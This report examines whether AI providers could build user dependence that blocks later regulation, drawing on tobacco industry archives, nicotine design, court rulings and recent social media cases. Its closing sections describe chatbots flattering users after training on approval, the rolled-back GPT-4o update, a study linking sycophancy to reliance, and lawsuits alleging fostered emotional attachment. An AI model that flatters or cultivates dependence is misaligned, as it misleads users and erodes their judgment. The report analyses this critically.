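# Could AI providers build dependence that blocks later restriction? Evidence from tobacco and similar industries

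## The question, the document archives and the history of tobacco regulation

Governments often decide to restrict a product long after it comes into wide use. By then people may need it, or feel that they do, and companies and public offices may have built their routines around it. A restriction here means any legal limit on selling, designing, developing or using a product, from a design rule to a ban. For artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether a provider, meaning a company that supplies an AI system to people or organisations, can make itself so hard to give up that a government can no longer impose a restriction it later judges necessary.

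Tobacco is the best-documented case of an industry that held off regulation while its customers found it hard to quit. Researchers tied smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but Congress did not give a federal agency broad power over tobacco products until 2009. Lawsuits between those dates made public millions of the companies' internal documents, including memos, research reports and messages that their writers mostly expected to keep private.

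The comparison with AI depends on a causal chain. A product becomes hard to give up. Its users and others who gain from it, such as growers, shopkeepers or employers, then have a stake in keeping it available. That stake becomes political cover, which is support from users, allied groups or officials that makes it safe for politicians to leave an industry alone. Restriction then comes late, comes in a weak form, or never comes. The chain can break at any point. Smokers who want to quit may welcome a cigarette tax, and people with a stake may never organise. Legislators may also stall for reasons that have little to do with users, such as doubt about the science. The chain can also form without anyone planning it. If a company simply makes something very useful, its customers will hate to lose it, and they may be right to object.

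In this report, reliance is regular use of a product for a task or need, whether or not stopping would be hard. A driver who lets her phone plan every trip relies on it, even if she could manage with road signs. Dependence is reliance that has become hard to end because of craving, attachment, lost skill or the cost of replacing the product. A coffee drinker who gets a headache on the first morning without coffee is mildly dependent. Addiction is the clinical form of dependence, with compulsive use despite harm. Entrenchment is a condition of a whole society, in which a restriction that was once easy to impose has become very difficult or politically impossible. A town could have kept cars out of a new district at little expense when it drew up the plans. Thirty years later, with the garages built and the bus line gone, a mayor who imposed the same rule would lose the next election.

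### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of why the timing of regulation matters. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in 1980, in a passage that Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* reproduces. He added that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Regulators therefore lack the evidence to justify acting early, and if they wait for it, the technology becomes entrenched.

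Collingridge measured the second half of the problem by "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be a mistake. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that he expected this cost to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and that he tested the idea on nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners forecast generous growth in demand and build for it, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true. Society then needs the power stations, even though nobody craves anything. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring small, flexible commitments, even if that meant losing some economies of scale.

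Unlike large AI systems, cigarettes need no special infrastructure, and a smoker can in principle stop on any day. Tobacco was hard to control mostly because of the smokers themselves and the people who earned a living from tobacco. A large AI system could be hard to control both because it needs expensive data centres and because it can become part of a person's daily habits.

Tobacco also complicates the idea that harm can't be foreseen early, because some people foresaw it and kept quiet. In 1958 three British scientists toured the US tobacco industry and reported that, with one exception, the people they met "believed that smoking causes lung cancer". Two years later R.J. Reynolds won a case brought over a smoker's cancer, *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.*, and the trial judge was satisfied that the jury had decided it on causation alone. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and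 Sutton, 1999) contrasts that verdict with a 1953 survey by the company's own scientist, Claude Teague, who concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and cancer. Ciresi and his co-authors were lawyers for the other side in later litigation, and their view that disclosure would "surely" have changed the verdict is an advocate's guess, but the papers they quote are public. For cigarettes, then, some of the ignorance that Collingridge treated as unavoidable existed because companies kept evidence to themselves.

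Critics have faulted Collingridge for drawing too sharp a line between technology and society, and Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how people affected by a technology would gain a say against powerful incumbents. His dilemma is also only a tendency. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, regulators have done fairly well when they understood how a technology causes harm, even if the technology was new, and when they could build precaution into equipment and official procedures. They have done worse when the danger depends on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and when its capabilities are diffuse, expanding and poorly defined. Smoking is a behavioural risk, while general-purpose AI seems to have both of the difficult features.

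### How the tobacco papers became public

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, but the industry turned over virtually no internal documents in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, according to Walburn (1999) in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*. Personal injury cases in the 1980s, especially one in New Jersey, forced the companies to turn over about 1.7 million pages, yet the industry still had not lost.

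In 1994 a whistleblower copied a few thousand pages from the Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation and sent a set, under the name "Mr. Butts", to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz gave them to the university library. The company sued to have them removed, but the court ruled that the public should have access, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. The California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal. A first analysis, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), appeared in the medical journal *JAMA*. Its main inference was that the company did not sincerely doubt the case against smoking, because its lawyers had steered scientists away from certain lines of research, and a company with sincere doubts would have had no reason to fear new studies.

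Also in 1994, the attorneys general of Mississippi, Minnesota, Florida and Texas sued the industry to recover what their states had spent on treating smokers. Minnesota's team, which also represented the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, guessed that the best material was still in the companies' files and their lawyers' offices, though many lawyers thought the leaked pages were enough evidence. The team took four years to get it. Company lawyers objected that they did not understand phrases such as "smoking and health". The state fought for sixteen months, through eight trial court orders and appeals as far as the US Supreme Court, just to obtain the indexes that the companies' lawyers had made of their own papers.

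The result was about 35 million pages, including some 40,000 documents that the companies had withheld as privileged (confidential communications between lawyer and client). Walburn writes that judges ordered their release because many contained science and no legal advice, and because privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud. The companies settled on 8 May 1998, just before the case went to the jury. They agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and had to place the papers in two depositories open to the public, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England.

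Later that year 46 other attorneys general signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the major companies, which required the companies to post their documents on websites as well. The federal government filed its own civil case in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had misled the public for decades. She ordered them to keep publishing documents from smoking lawsuits for another 15 years, and the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals in 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

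UCSF opened a digital library in 2002 with 40 million pages. It held about 70 million by 2009, when Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues judged in *Open doorway to truth* that no comparable archive existed. Glantz, in *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library*, later put the tobacco collection at 103 million pages in 17.7 million documents. The library has since expanded beyond tobacco, and Tasker counts more than 26 million documents overall in *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*. The collections she lists as new in 2025 concern vaping, opioids, a vaccine and industrial chemicals, and none comes from an AI provider. Outsiders can read what tobacco executives wrote to one another but mostly cannot do the same for AI companies, so the evidence on AI is weaker than the evidence on tobacco.

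### What the archive cannot show

Lawyers shaped this record at every stage. Minnesota's team copied only one or two per cent of the documents that arrived in Minneapolis, choosing pages that would work as trial exhibits, and other states then built their cases on the same selection. The rest is open to researchers, but it is vast and badly organised, and Walburn remembers going through thousands of pages on tobacco beetles.

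The archives are incomplete because tobacco companies destroyed some of their documents. Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, wrote a note by hand with instructions to ship documents to Cologne, where the company had a research facility, and to send anything important to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy". Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) quotes Judge Kessler's finding that the defendants had suppressed research and destroyed documents, partly to avoid regulation. In 2004 she fined Philip Morris and its parent company $2.75 million for deleting e-mail over at least two years, despite her 1999 order to preserve it. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Fines Philip Morris $2.75 Million for E-Mail Destruction* (2004) notes that the messages involved eleven employees, some in the company's most senior posts.

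The archives also have gaps because companies still withhold papers as privileged or as trade secrets, and because the collections cover only firms that plaintiffs sued. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* therefore had no documents from Imperial Tobacco, JTI or Swedish Match. Coverage is also thinner for later years. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* found detailed work by Philip Morris on understanding addiction only up to 2006.

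These gaps bias the record in different directions. Because companies destroyed papers, *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its findings as a conservative account of what the industry did. That is reasonable as a judgment of how much the industry did. But plaintiffs' lawyers picked out the most quoted memos for their effect on a jury, and a striking line from one executive may never have become company policy.

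The largest limit of the documents is that they cannot by themselves show what effect the companies had. A memo that proposes to rally smokers against a tax is good evidence of what its writer wanted, but establishing whether legislators voted the tax down because of the rally takes voting records, dates, opinion polls and, ideally, a similar place where no one organised a rally. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study of how companies tried to sway an expert report on less harmful tobacco products, acknowledges that the written record alone could not establish that the companies' presentations had changed the outcome. Court findings are stronger evidence than single memos because the defendants had a chance to answer. Kessler did not accept everything the government alleged. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she found no proof that companies had deliberately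 chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes.

### US tobacco regulation, 1950 to 2009

Most of the dates below come from *Legislation*, a list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Others come from ACHI's *Federal and State Tobacco Policy Efforts* (2019), and those for the cancer research come from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Not Another 50*.

| Year | Event |
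|---|---|
| 1950 | Morton Levin publishes a major study linking smoking to lung cancer |
| 1964 | The Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, issues a report linking smoking to lung cancer |
| 1965 | Congress requires a mild warning on cigarette packs and prohibits any other health warning there |
| 1967 | The Federal Communications Commission makes stations that carry cigarette advertisements give airtime to antismoking messages |
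| 1969 | Congress passes a ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio, and bars states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds |
| 1970–1976 | Congress exempts tobacco from laws on controlled substances, consumer products, toxic chemicals and hazardous substances |
| 1984 | Congress requires four rotating warnings and a confidential list of ingredients |
| 1987–1989 | Congress bans smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours, then up to six |
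| 1992 | Congress makes certain health grants depend on states' enforcing limits on sales to minors |
| 1998 | The Master Settlement Agreement restricts marketing and promises $206 billion to 46 states |
| 2000 | The Supreme Court rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no authority over tobacco as ordinarily sold |
| 2006 | A federal court finds the major companies liable under the racketeering law |
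| 2009 | The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gives the FDA that authority |

In the 45 years between the Surgeon General's report and the 2009 law, Congress regulated what tobacco companies told the public and where people could smoke, but barely regulated the cigarette itself. No federal agency had the power to review new tobacco products before sale or require changes to existing ones until 2009, according to US Tobacco Atlas' *The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, 2009*.

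Some of the early measures also benefited the industry. The 1969 law included pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Its broadcast ban also ended the mandatory antismoking messages in 1971, along with the advertisements they answered, according to CDC's *Federal Policy and Legislation*.

The exemptions of the 1970s are harder to explain by slow science, because they came after the official finding on cancer and took away tools that regulators might have used. The American Public Health Association petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to cap the tar in a cigarette at 21 milligrams, and in 1976 Congress amended the law so that "hazardous substance" no longer covered tobacco. The CDC's list gives no motive for the change. Legislators who feared angry smokers would have voted for it, but so would legislators who were listening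 only to growers or the companies.

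## How cigarette makers designed for nicotine addiction

Tobacco was hard to give up long before cigarette companies existed, because the leaf naturally contains nicotine. The companies' internal documents are evidence that manufacturers also studied how much nicotine their customers needed and designed cigarettes to supply it.

Much of the detail comes from an investigation that the FDA formally opened in February 1994. David Kessler, then its commissioner, described it in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004). He was a government witness, and he shares a surname with Judge Gladys Kessler, who heard the case. His investigators were searching for evidence of intent because the law defined a drug partly as an article "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body".

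### Speed and dose

When a smoker inhales, nicotine passes from the lungs into the blood and reaches the brain within seconds. There it acts on receptors for one of the body's own chemical messengers and triggers the release of dopamine, which helps the brain learn which actions to repeat. Each puff delivers a small dose right after the smoker inhales. According to the FDA's 1995 analysis, animals will work for nicotine that comes in bursts, as in smoking, but are far less likely to work for a continuous supply.

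The dose also has to be large enough. William Farone, who directed applied research at Philip Morris in the late 1970s and early 1980s, told the FDA that companies had established by then that smokers needed a minimum level of nicotine. A smoker who got too little would change brands or quit. This became a commercial problem when health-conscious smokers began asking for less tar, the sticky part of smoke that carries many of its cancer-causing chemicals. The obvious ways of removing tar also remove nicotine.

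In the early 1980s, two Philip Morris scientists, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, showed that rats would press a lever to inject themselves with nicotine, a standard test for addictive drugs. David Kessler testified for the U.S. Department of Justice that the company repeatedly stopped them from publishing. But nicotine was a fairly weak reward compared with others, and DeNoble saw no physical dependence in the rats, though his way of looking for it was crude. The company did part of the research to find a nicotine substitute that would not harm the heart.

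### Leaf blending and Y-1

The simplest way to control nicotine was to choose which leaves to use. Some types of tobacco contain more nicotine than others, and leaves high on the stalk contain more than those lower down. When FDA staff visited a Philip Morris plant in Richmond, Virginia, company representatives insisted that the ratio of tar to nicotine was always 15 to 1. That evening, the staff noticed that one of the company's lighter brands had a ratio closer to 10 to 1, and the next day the company conceded that the ratio could change.

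The FDA's laboratory then measured the tobacco in three versions of Merit, a Philip Morris brand. Nicotine made up 1.46 per cent of the tobacco in the regular version, 1.67 per cent in the light one and 1.99 per cent in Ultima, the lightest. The lightest cigarette probably did not end up with the strongest tobacco by accident, and the manufacturers later confirmed in a joint submission that they used blending to control nicotine. The laboratory also found that nicotine content varied about as little between cigarettes as a drug's content does between tablets, though this consistency proves little, since brewers also want every bottle to have the same strength.

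Brown & Williamson used conventional breeding and genetic engineering to develop Y-1, a tobacco with about 6 per cent nicotine by weight, well above any standard commercial variety. According to a July 1985 company memo, test cigarettes made with Y-1 had 25 to 30 per cent less tar per unit of nicotine than the matching Merit styles.

Jeffrey Wigand, a former research scientist at the company, told the FDA to look for a patent, and the agency's librarian found a Brazilian one, written in Portuguese. In May 1994, company representatives told the FDA that the company had not bred tobacco to control nicotine. In June, they admitted that it had, after officials confronted them with evidence that Y-1 grown in Brazil had reached the United States. By then the company had 3.5 to 4 million pounds of Y-1 in stock and had used it in about five varieties of cigarette sold to Americans.

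Brown & Williamson explained that it wanted to keep nicotine steady while lowering tar. That could have been a reasonable aim. If a smoker takes in the same amount of nicotine each day, a cigarette with less tar per milligram of nicotine should expose her to less tar, so she would stay addicted but perhaps at a lower risk. The company could have made that argument to the FDA in May, but it chose to deny the breeding.

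### Ammonia and pH

Companies could also change the chemical form of nicotine without adding more of it. Some of the nicotine in smoke carries an extra proton and stays bound in salts. The rest, called free nicotine, evaporates and crosses membranes more easily. Ammonia is a base, so it raises the pH and pulls protons off the bound nicotine, leaving more nicotine free.

According to an R.J. Reynolds paper, Philip Morris began using ammonia in 1965 and increased its use until 1974, and its sales rose dramatically over the same years. In another paper, stamped "Secret", R.J. Reynolds calculated that smoke from Philip Morris's Marlboro had almost three times as much free nicotine as smoke from its own Winston. A Brown & Williamson handbook from February 1991 linked free nicotine to greater "impact" and "satisfaction".

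A Brown & Williamson file note of January 1980 gives the clearest figures. It lists Marlboro at 1.15 milligrams of nicotine per cigarette, of which 0.33 was free, at a smoke pH of 5.9, and Merit at 0.64 milligrams, of which 0.32 was free, at a pH of 6.4. The writer concluded that, in theory, a smoker would notice little difference in physiological satisfaction between the two.

It is much less certain whether ammonia put more nicotine into smokers. In favour of the idea, researchers at British American Tobacco, the parent of Brown & Williamson, reported that smokers' reactions correlated more closely with "extractable" nicotine (roughly, free nicotine) than with total nicotine, and linked this to nicotine reaching the brain sooner. In June 1994 Frank Gullotta, a Philip Morris researcher, reported that raising the pH of the tobacco had increased both smokers' brain-wave responses and the effects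 they described. He attributed this to the form of the nicotine, since the amount had not changed.

None of these results came from measuring nicotine in smokers' blood, and the link with sales is weak evidence because Marlboro also had very successful advertising. The 1980 note gives free-nicotine shares of 28.7 and 50 per cent, but simple acid-base chemistry would put both brands under 3 per cent. In water, half of all nicotine is free at a pH of about 8, and the free share falls roughly tenfold for each unit below that. Smoke is not water, but the company was evidently using its own index. The form of the nicotine may also matter little, because the lungs have a huge surface and hold their pH fairly steady, which may let them absorb most inhaled nicotine in any form.

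Brown & Williamson's lawyers told the FDA that one common ammonia compound was added mainly for taste, and that its effect on nicotine was incidental. The FDA did no uptake studies because it needed to know only what the companies intended. The papers are good evidence that several companies believed ammonia made cigarettes more satisfying and acted on that belief, but they don't show how much ammonia affected anyone's addiction.

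### "Light" cigarettes and compensation

Filters gave makers another means of control, because tiny ventilation holes around the filter let in air that dilutes the smoke. The journalist Alix Freedman described how the official tar and nicotine ratings came from a machine that took one 35-millilitre puff every minute. The machine never covered the holes or puffed harder, as a smoker who wanted more nicotine might.

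Many smokers made up for the reduced nicotine delivery of light cigarettes by taking in more smoke. British American Tobacco acknowledged in a 1978 memo that "a majority of habitual smokers compensate for changed delivery". In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit found that smokers compensated by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply, holding smoke in longer, blocking the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers or lips, and smoking more cigarettes. The extra smoke brings extra tar, so a person who switched to a light brand for her health could end up with about as much tar as before.

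The companies argued that buyers understood this, just as people know that several low-caffeine sodas can add up to a lot of caffeine. The court rejected the comparison because smokers adjust their puffing largely without noticing.

Judge Kessler found that by the late 1960s and early 1970s the companies knew low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to be healthier, yet kept promoting them to smokers who were worried or thinking of quitting. A spokeswoman for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, told Freedman that the industry had "never made a health claim about lower-tar cigarettes", but the court's findings contradict her. Philip Morris and its rivals eventually had to publish statements, reproduced in Stops With Me's *Corrective statements*, admitting that many smokers switch to light cigarettes "rather than quitting" because they wrongly think light cigarettes are less harmful.

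The ruling does not establish how many people would otherwise have quit. Under fraud law, the government had to show that a reasonable buyer would care about the false statements, but it did not have to prove that any particular smoker kept smoking because of them.

### Young smokers

Cigarette companies lose customers every year as smokers quit or die, and few adults start smoking to replace them. David Kessler testified for the U.S. Department of Justice that nearly 90 per cent of the people who become addicted start using tobacco as children or adolescents.

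Claude Teague, the R.J. Reynolds scientist who had surveyed the cancer evidence in 1953, wrote in memos of 1972 and 1973 that the physical effects of smoking are "unneeded" and rather unpleasant for a beginner but become overwhelmingly important to a confirmed smoker. Nicotine could therefore keep people smoking but could not get them to start. Teague wrote that the company would have to persuade beginners to try smoking for "wholly irrational reasons", and that it needed its share of the youth market "to survive and prosper over the long term". A company planning report of March 1976 noted that 14-to-18-year-olds were a growing part of the smoking population and called for a successful new brand in that market.

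Judge Kessler found that the cigarette companies had marketed to young people and falsely denied it. She called these young people "replacement smokers" whom the companies "avidly sought", as quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Teague's memos show that people inside R.J. Reynolds believed teenagers learn to smoke for social reasons and adults continue for physical ones.

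### What companies knew and what they told the public

In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in a confidential memo, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A year later the Surgeon General's committee classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* traces that choice partly to a pharmacologist on the committee with undisclosed ties to the industry, who persuaded his colleagues to use older World Health Organization definitions. The Surgeon General did not call nicotine addictive until 1988.

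The company's research is consistent with the lawyer's statement. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) examined papers that Brown & Williamson and its parent company produced between 1962 and 1984. Employees consistently treated nicotine as the drug that explained why people used tobacco. The companies publicly attributed nicotine's presence to taste or flavour, but the paper found little sign that they had researched either.

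The private statements below, and the public ones beside them, come from the ruling of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

| Year | Audience | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Private | A Philip Morris scientist tells the company's president that calling smoking a habit is "simply not an adequate explanation" |
| 1982 | Public | The Tobacco Institute compares attachment to smoking with attachment to tennis, jogging, candy and hamburgers |
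| 1985 | Private | Philip Morris's top managers hear that most smokers wish they did not smoke |
| 1988 | Public | The Tobacco Institute likens the feelings of people who quit to the frustration of giving up "any desired habit" |
| 1991 | Private | An R.J. Reynolds research report states: "We are basically in the nicotine business" |
| 1994 | Public | A Tobacco Institute official denies on television that nicotine causes any "chemical addiction" |
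| 1997 | Public | Philip Morris's chief executive compares cigarettes with Gummi Bears |

The companies had a legal reason to keep denying that smoking was addictive. They could not defend smoking as a "free choice" if the smoker was addicted, according to a Tobacco Institute memo quoted in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. In October 1997, Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". It accepted this in its own name in 2000, when the federal racketeering case was already under way.

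### Judge Kessler's findings and the appeal

In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Kessler (2006) found that the companies had recognised nicotine as addictive decades before outside scientists did, had designed cigarettes to deliver enough of it to create and sustain addiction, and had falsely denied both. She found fraud in most of the areas the government alleged, but its claim about less hazardous cigarettes failed.

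The companies argued on appeal, among other things, that scientists had changed their definition of "addiction" over the years and the industry had merely kept to the older, narrower one. The appeals judges accepted that definitions had changed but upheld the finding. Industry representatives had also testified that nicotine did not cause "dependence", so the dispute was not only about the definition of "addiction". The companies never challenged the detailed findings about what they knew.

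The appeals judges upheld the findings on addiction and "light" cigarettes, and held all the manufacturers that appealed liable. They dismissed the two trade organisations from the case and struck out or sent back four parts of the trial court's orders. One part concerned how the orders applied to subsidiaries, according to the summary in FindLaw's *US v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). An appeals court overturns a trial judge's findings of fact only when they are clearly wrong, so the decision was not a fresh judgment on the science.

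R.J. Reynolds's (2010) best argument in its unsuccessful petition to the Supreme Court was that nobody had alleged or found that any individual at the companies said something he believed to be false. In a large company, an executive can speak to the press without having read the laboratory's reports. The appeals judges had also doubted that a court could establish intent to deceive by combining what different employees knew. But they upheld Judge Kessler's ruling because the evidence allowed her to infer that senior executives knew about the research, or at least spoke with reckless disregard for the truth.

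### Addiction beyond nicotine

Philip Morris's later research suggests that nicotine alone does not explain why people become addicted to smoking. Between 2000 and 2005 the company set up three groups of its own scientists to study why people smoke, and their papers are the main evidence in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The first group concluded that a smoker's psychology, social circles and stage of smoking mattered as much as the drug. The second estimated in 2005 that nicotine by itself could cause dependence in 2 to 50 per cent of people who used it, a range so wide that it mostly reflects the scientists' uncertainty.

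Company scientists were particularly interested in "chippers", who smoke five or fewer cigarettes a day, on at least four days a week, for years without becoming physically dependent. They thought that as many as a quarter of smokers might be chippers, and that many of these had once smoked more heavily. The third group suggested that California's smoking restrictions, cigarette prices and antismoking advertising might have helped turn regular smokers into chippers.

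Philip Morris had reason to favor this theory because it was facing lawsuits, and a theory with many causes puts less of the blame on the company. But the papers were internal, the company was by then telling the public that nicotine was addictive, and independent research also finds that social cues play a large role. An ashtray, a beer or a friend who smokes can trigger a craving before the smoker takes in any nicotine.

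If the groups were right, how hard it is to quit depends on advertising, price and where people may smoke, as well as on the nicotine dose. The industry worked on all of these. A product with no drug in it might therefore produce some of the same difficulty in quitting. The tobacco papers cannot show how much, because every smoker in them was also taking nicotine.

### The pattern a regulator would look for

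A regulator examining a different product could look for company research on how hard customers find it to quit, a later design change that makes quitting harder, and public statements that deny the problem. Any one of these can be innocent. A company may study withdrawal in order to reduce it, people may use a redesigned product more because it has improved, and executives may deny a problem they do not know about. The case becomes strong when the same people, or people who report to one another, did all three in that order.

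The FDA found much of this evidence without suing anyone. The agency found Y-1 through patents, measured the nicotine in Merit cigarettes in its own laboratory, and learned from former employees where to look. These sources showed more about how cigarettes worked than about what their makers believed about addiction. David Kessler testified that the evidence of intent grew substantially in May 1994, when he read the leaked Brown & Williamson papers, including the general counsel's 1963 memo.

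## How social media and AI chatbots hold personal users

Cigarette companies' own scientists never worked out how much of the difficulty of quitting smoking came from nicotine and how much from habit and surroundings. Social media and AI chatbots contain no drug, so if people find them hard to give up, the cause must be the design, what users get out of them, or the users' own lives. In 2026 American juries and state governments examined the designs, starting with social media.

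### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six, and testified that her compulsive use had worsened her depression and her distress about her looks. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent of the total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

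Her lawyers built the case on design features such as infinite scroll (a feed with no bottom), autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. Kaley told the jury that she used to run to the bathroom at school to check how many "likes" her posts had received. The lawyers had a legal reason to focus on features, because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The jurors were therefore told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). This meant they could not consider that people also return to an app because they like what is on it.

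The jury saw internal Meta documents about attracting and keeping young users. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds returned to Instagram at four times the rate for rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents resemble the R.J. Reynolds memos on teenage smokers because both companies thought of children as future customers. They are weaker evidence about dependence, because people also keep coming back to a product that is good. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made roughly this argument when he testified, asking why people would "keep using the product" if they were not having a good experience. The argument does not work for cigarettes, since Philip Morris's managers heard in 1985 that most smokers wished they did not smoke. Whether it works for Instagram depends on how many users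 wish they used it less.

Meta blamed Kaley's troubles on a turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and produced data showing she had watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling short videos, for an average of about one minute a day. But her lawyers only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, and ten of the twelve jurors consistently agreed that the companies were liable.

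The trial judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The lawsuit was a test case for about 2,000 similar ones. The verdict concerns one heavily affected person, so it cannot show how hard a typical user would find it to leave Instagram.

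### The Meta settlement

In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over similar claims. Less than ten days later the company settled with 47 state attorneys general, the District of Columbia and three US territories. It admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Meta guaranteed the states $12 billion and agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers. The terms below come from *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) and *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026).

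| Feature | What Meta agreed to do for teenagers |
|---|---|
| Daily time | Set a two-hour default limit that only a parent can change |
| Night use | Block access between midnight and 6 a.m. |
| Notifications | Send no push notifications during school hours |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed that is not personalised |
| Likes and reactions | Hide the counts by default |
| Beauty filters | Bar certain filters that imitate cosmetic procedures |
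| Long sessions | Show prompts that suggest a pause |
| Age checks | Distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults within a year |

Several of these terms undo features that Kaley's lawyers had attacked, but infinite scroll stays. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether the changes reduced compulsive use.

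If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent rules and comparable payments, Meta will owe about $5 billion more and will tighten its own time limits. The condition makes commercial sense, because a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok instead. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, called this condition a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and found no precedent for it. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, which receives $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle.

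The popularity of Facebook and Instagram did not prevent the states from winning limits on daily hours in the settlement. But the limits cover only teenagers, who cannot vote and whose parents often want such rules, and the states did not try to limit adults' hours.

### Flattery and training on approval

A chatbot can hold a user's attention without posts from other people because it writes each reply for that user. Its manner comes partly from training on human approval. People rate or compare answers, the provider builds a scoring system that predicts their ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Most people like agreement and praise, so this process can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody at the company wants one. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

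OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It released an update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained of absurd praise. The company admitted that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In May, it explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the model's test scores looked good and users in a small comparison seemed to like it.

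Flattery matters for dependence if it makes people come back. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Being willing to return is not the same as being dependent, but it gives a provider that trains its models on user approval a commercial reason to leave some flattery in.

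In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General (2026) describes sycophancy as a feature that the company designed to draw users into ever deeper conversations. OpenAI's account of the April update suggests an accident that the company reversed within days. Both could be partly right, since GPT-4o was agreeable before and after that update. Florida also cites a *Washington Post* count of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" to users about ten times as often as "no". That figure is hard to interpret, because "yes" is the right answer to most of what people ask chatbots.

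### Memory and simulated affection

OpenAI began adding memory to ChatGPT in 2024, allowing it to draw on a user's earlier conversations. This saves users from repeating background such as their medical history or the plot of a novel they are writing. It also adds a switching cost, because a rival's chatbot starts without that history. A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, data and skill by moving to another supplier. Florida alleges that memory, which was on by default, let ChatGPT simulate a "personal" connection. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

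Chatbots also use the language of friendship. Tech Justice Law's private complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that GPT-4o told a man who called it his "bestie" that it would be with him "forever and always", and that OpenAI deliberately designed the model to foster emotional dependence. Dependence could also develop without that intent. Chatbots learn from human writing, in which a person who confides in someone usually gets a warm reply, and users then reward the warmth. Some users became so attached to GPT-4o that they protested when OpenAI withdrew it.

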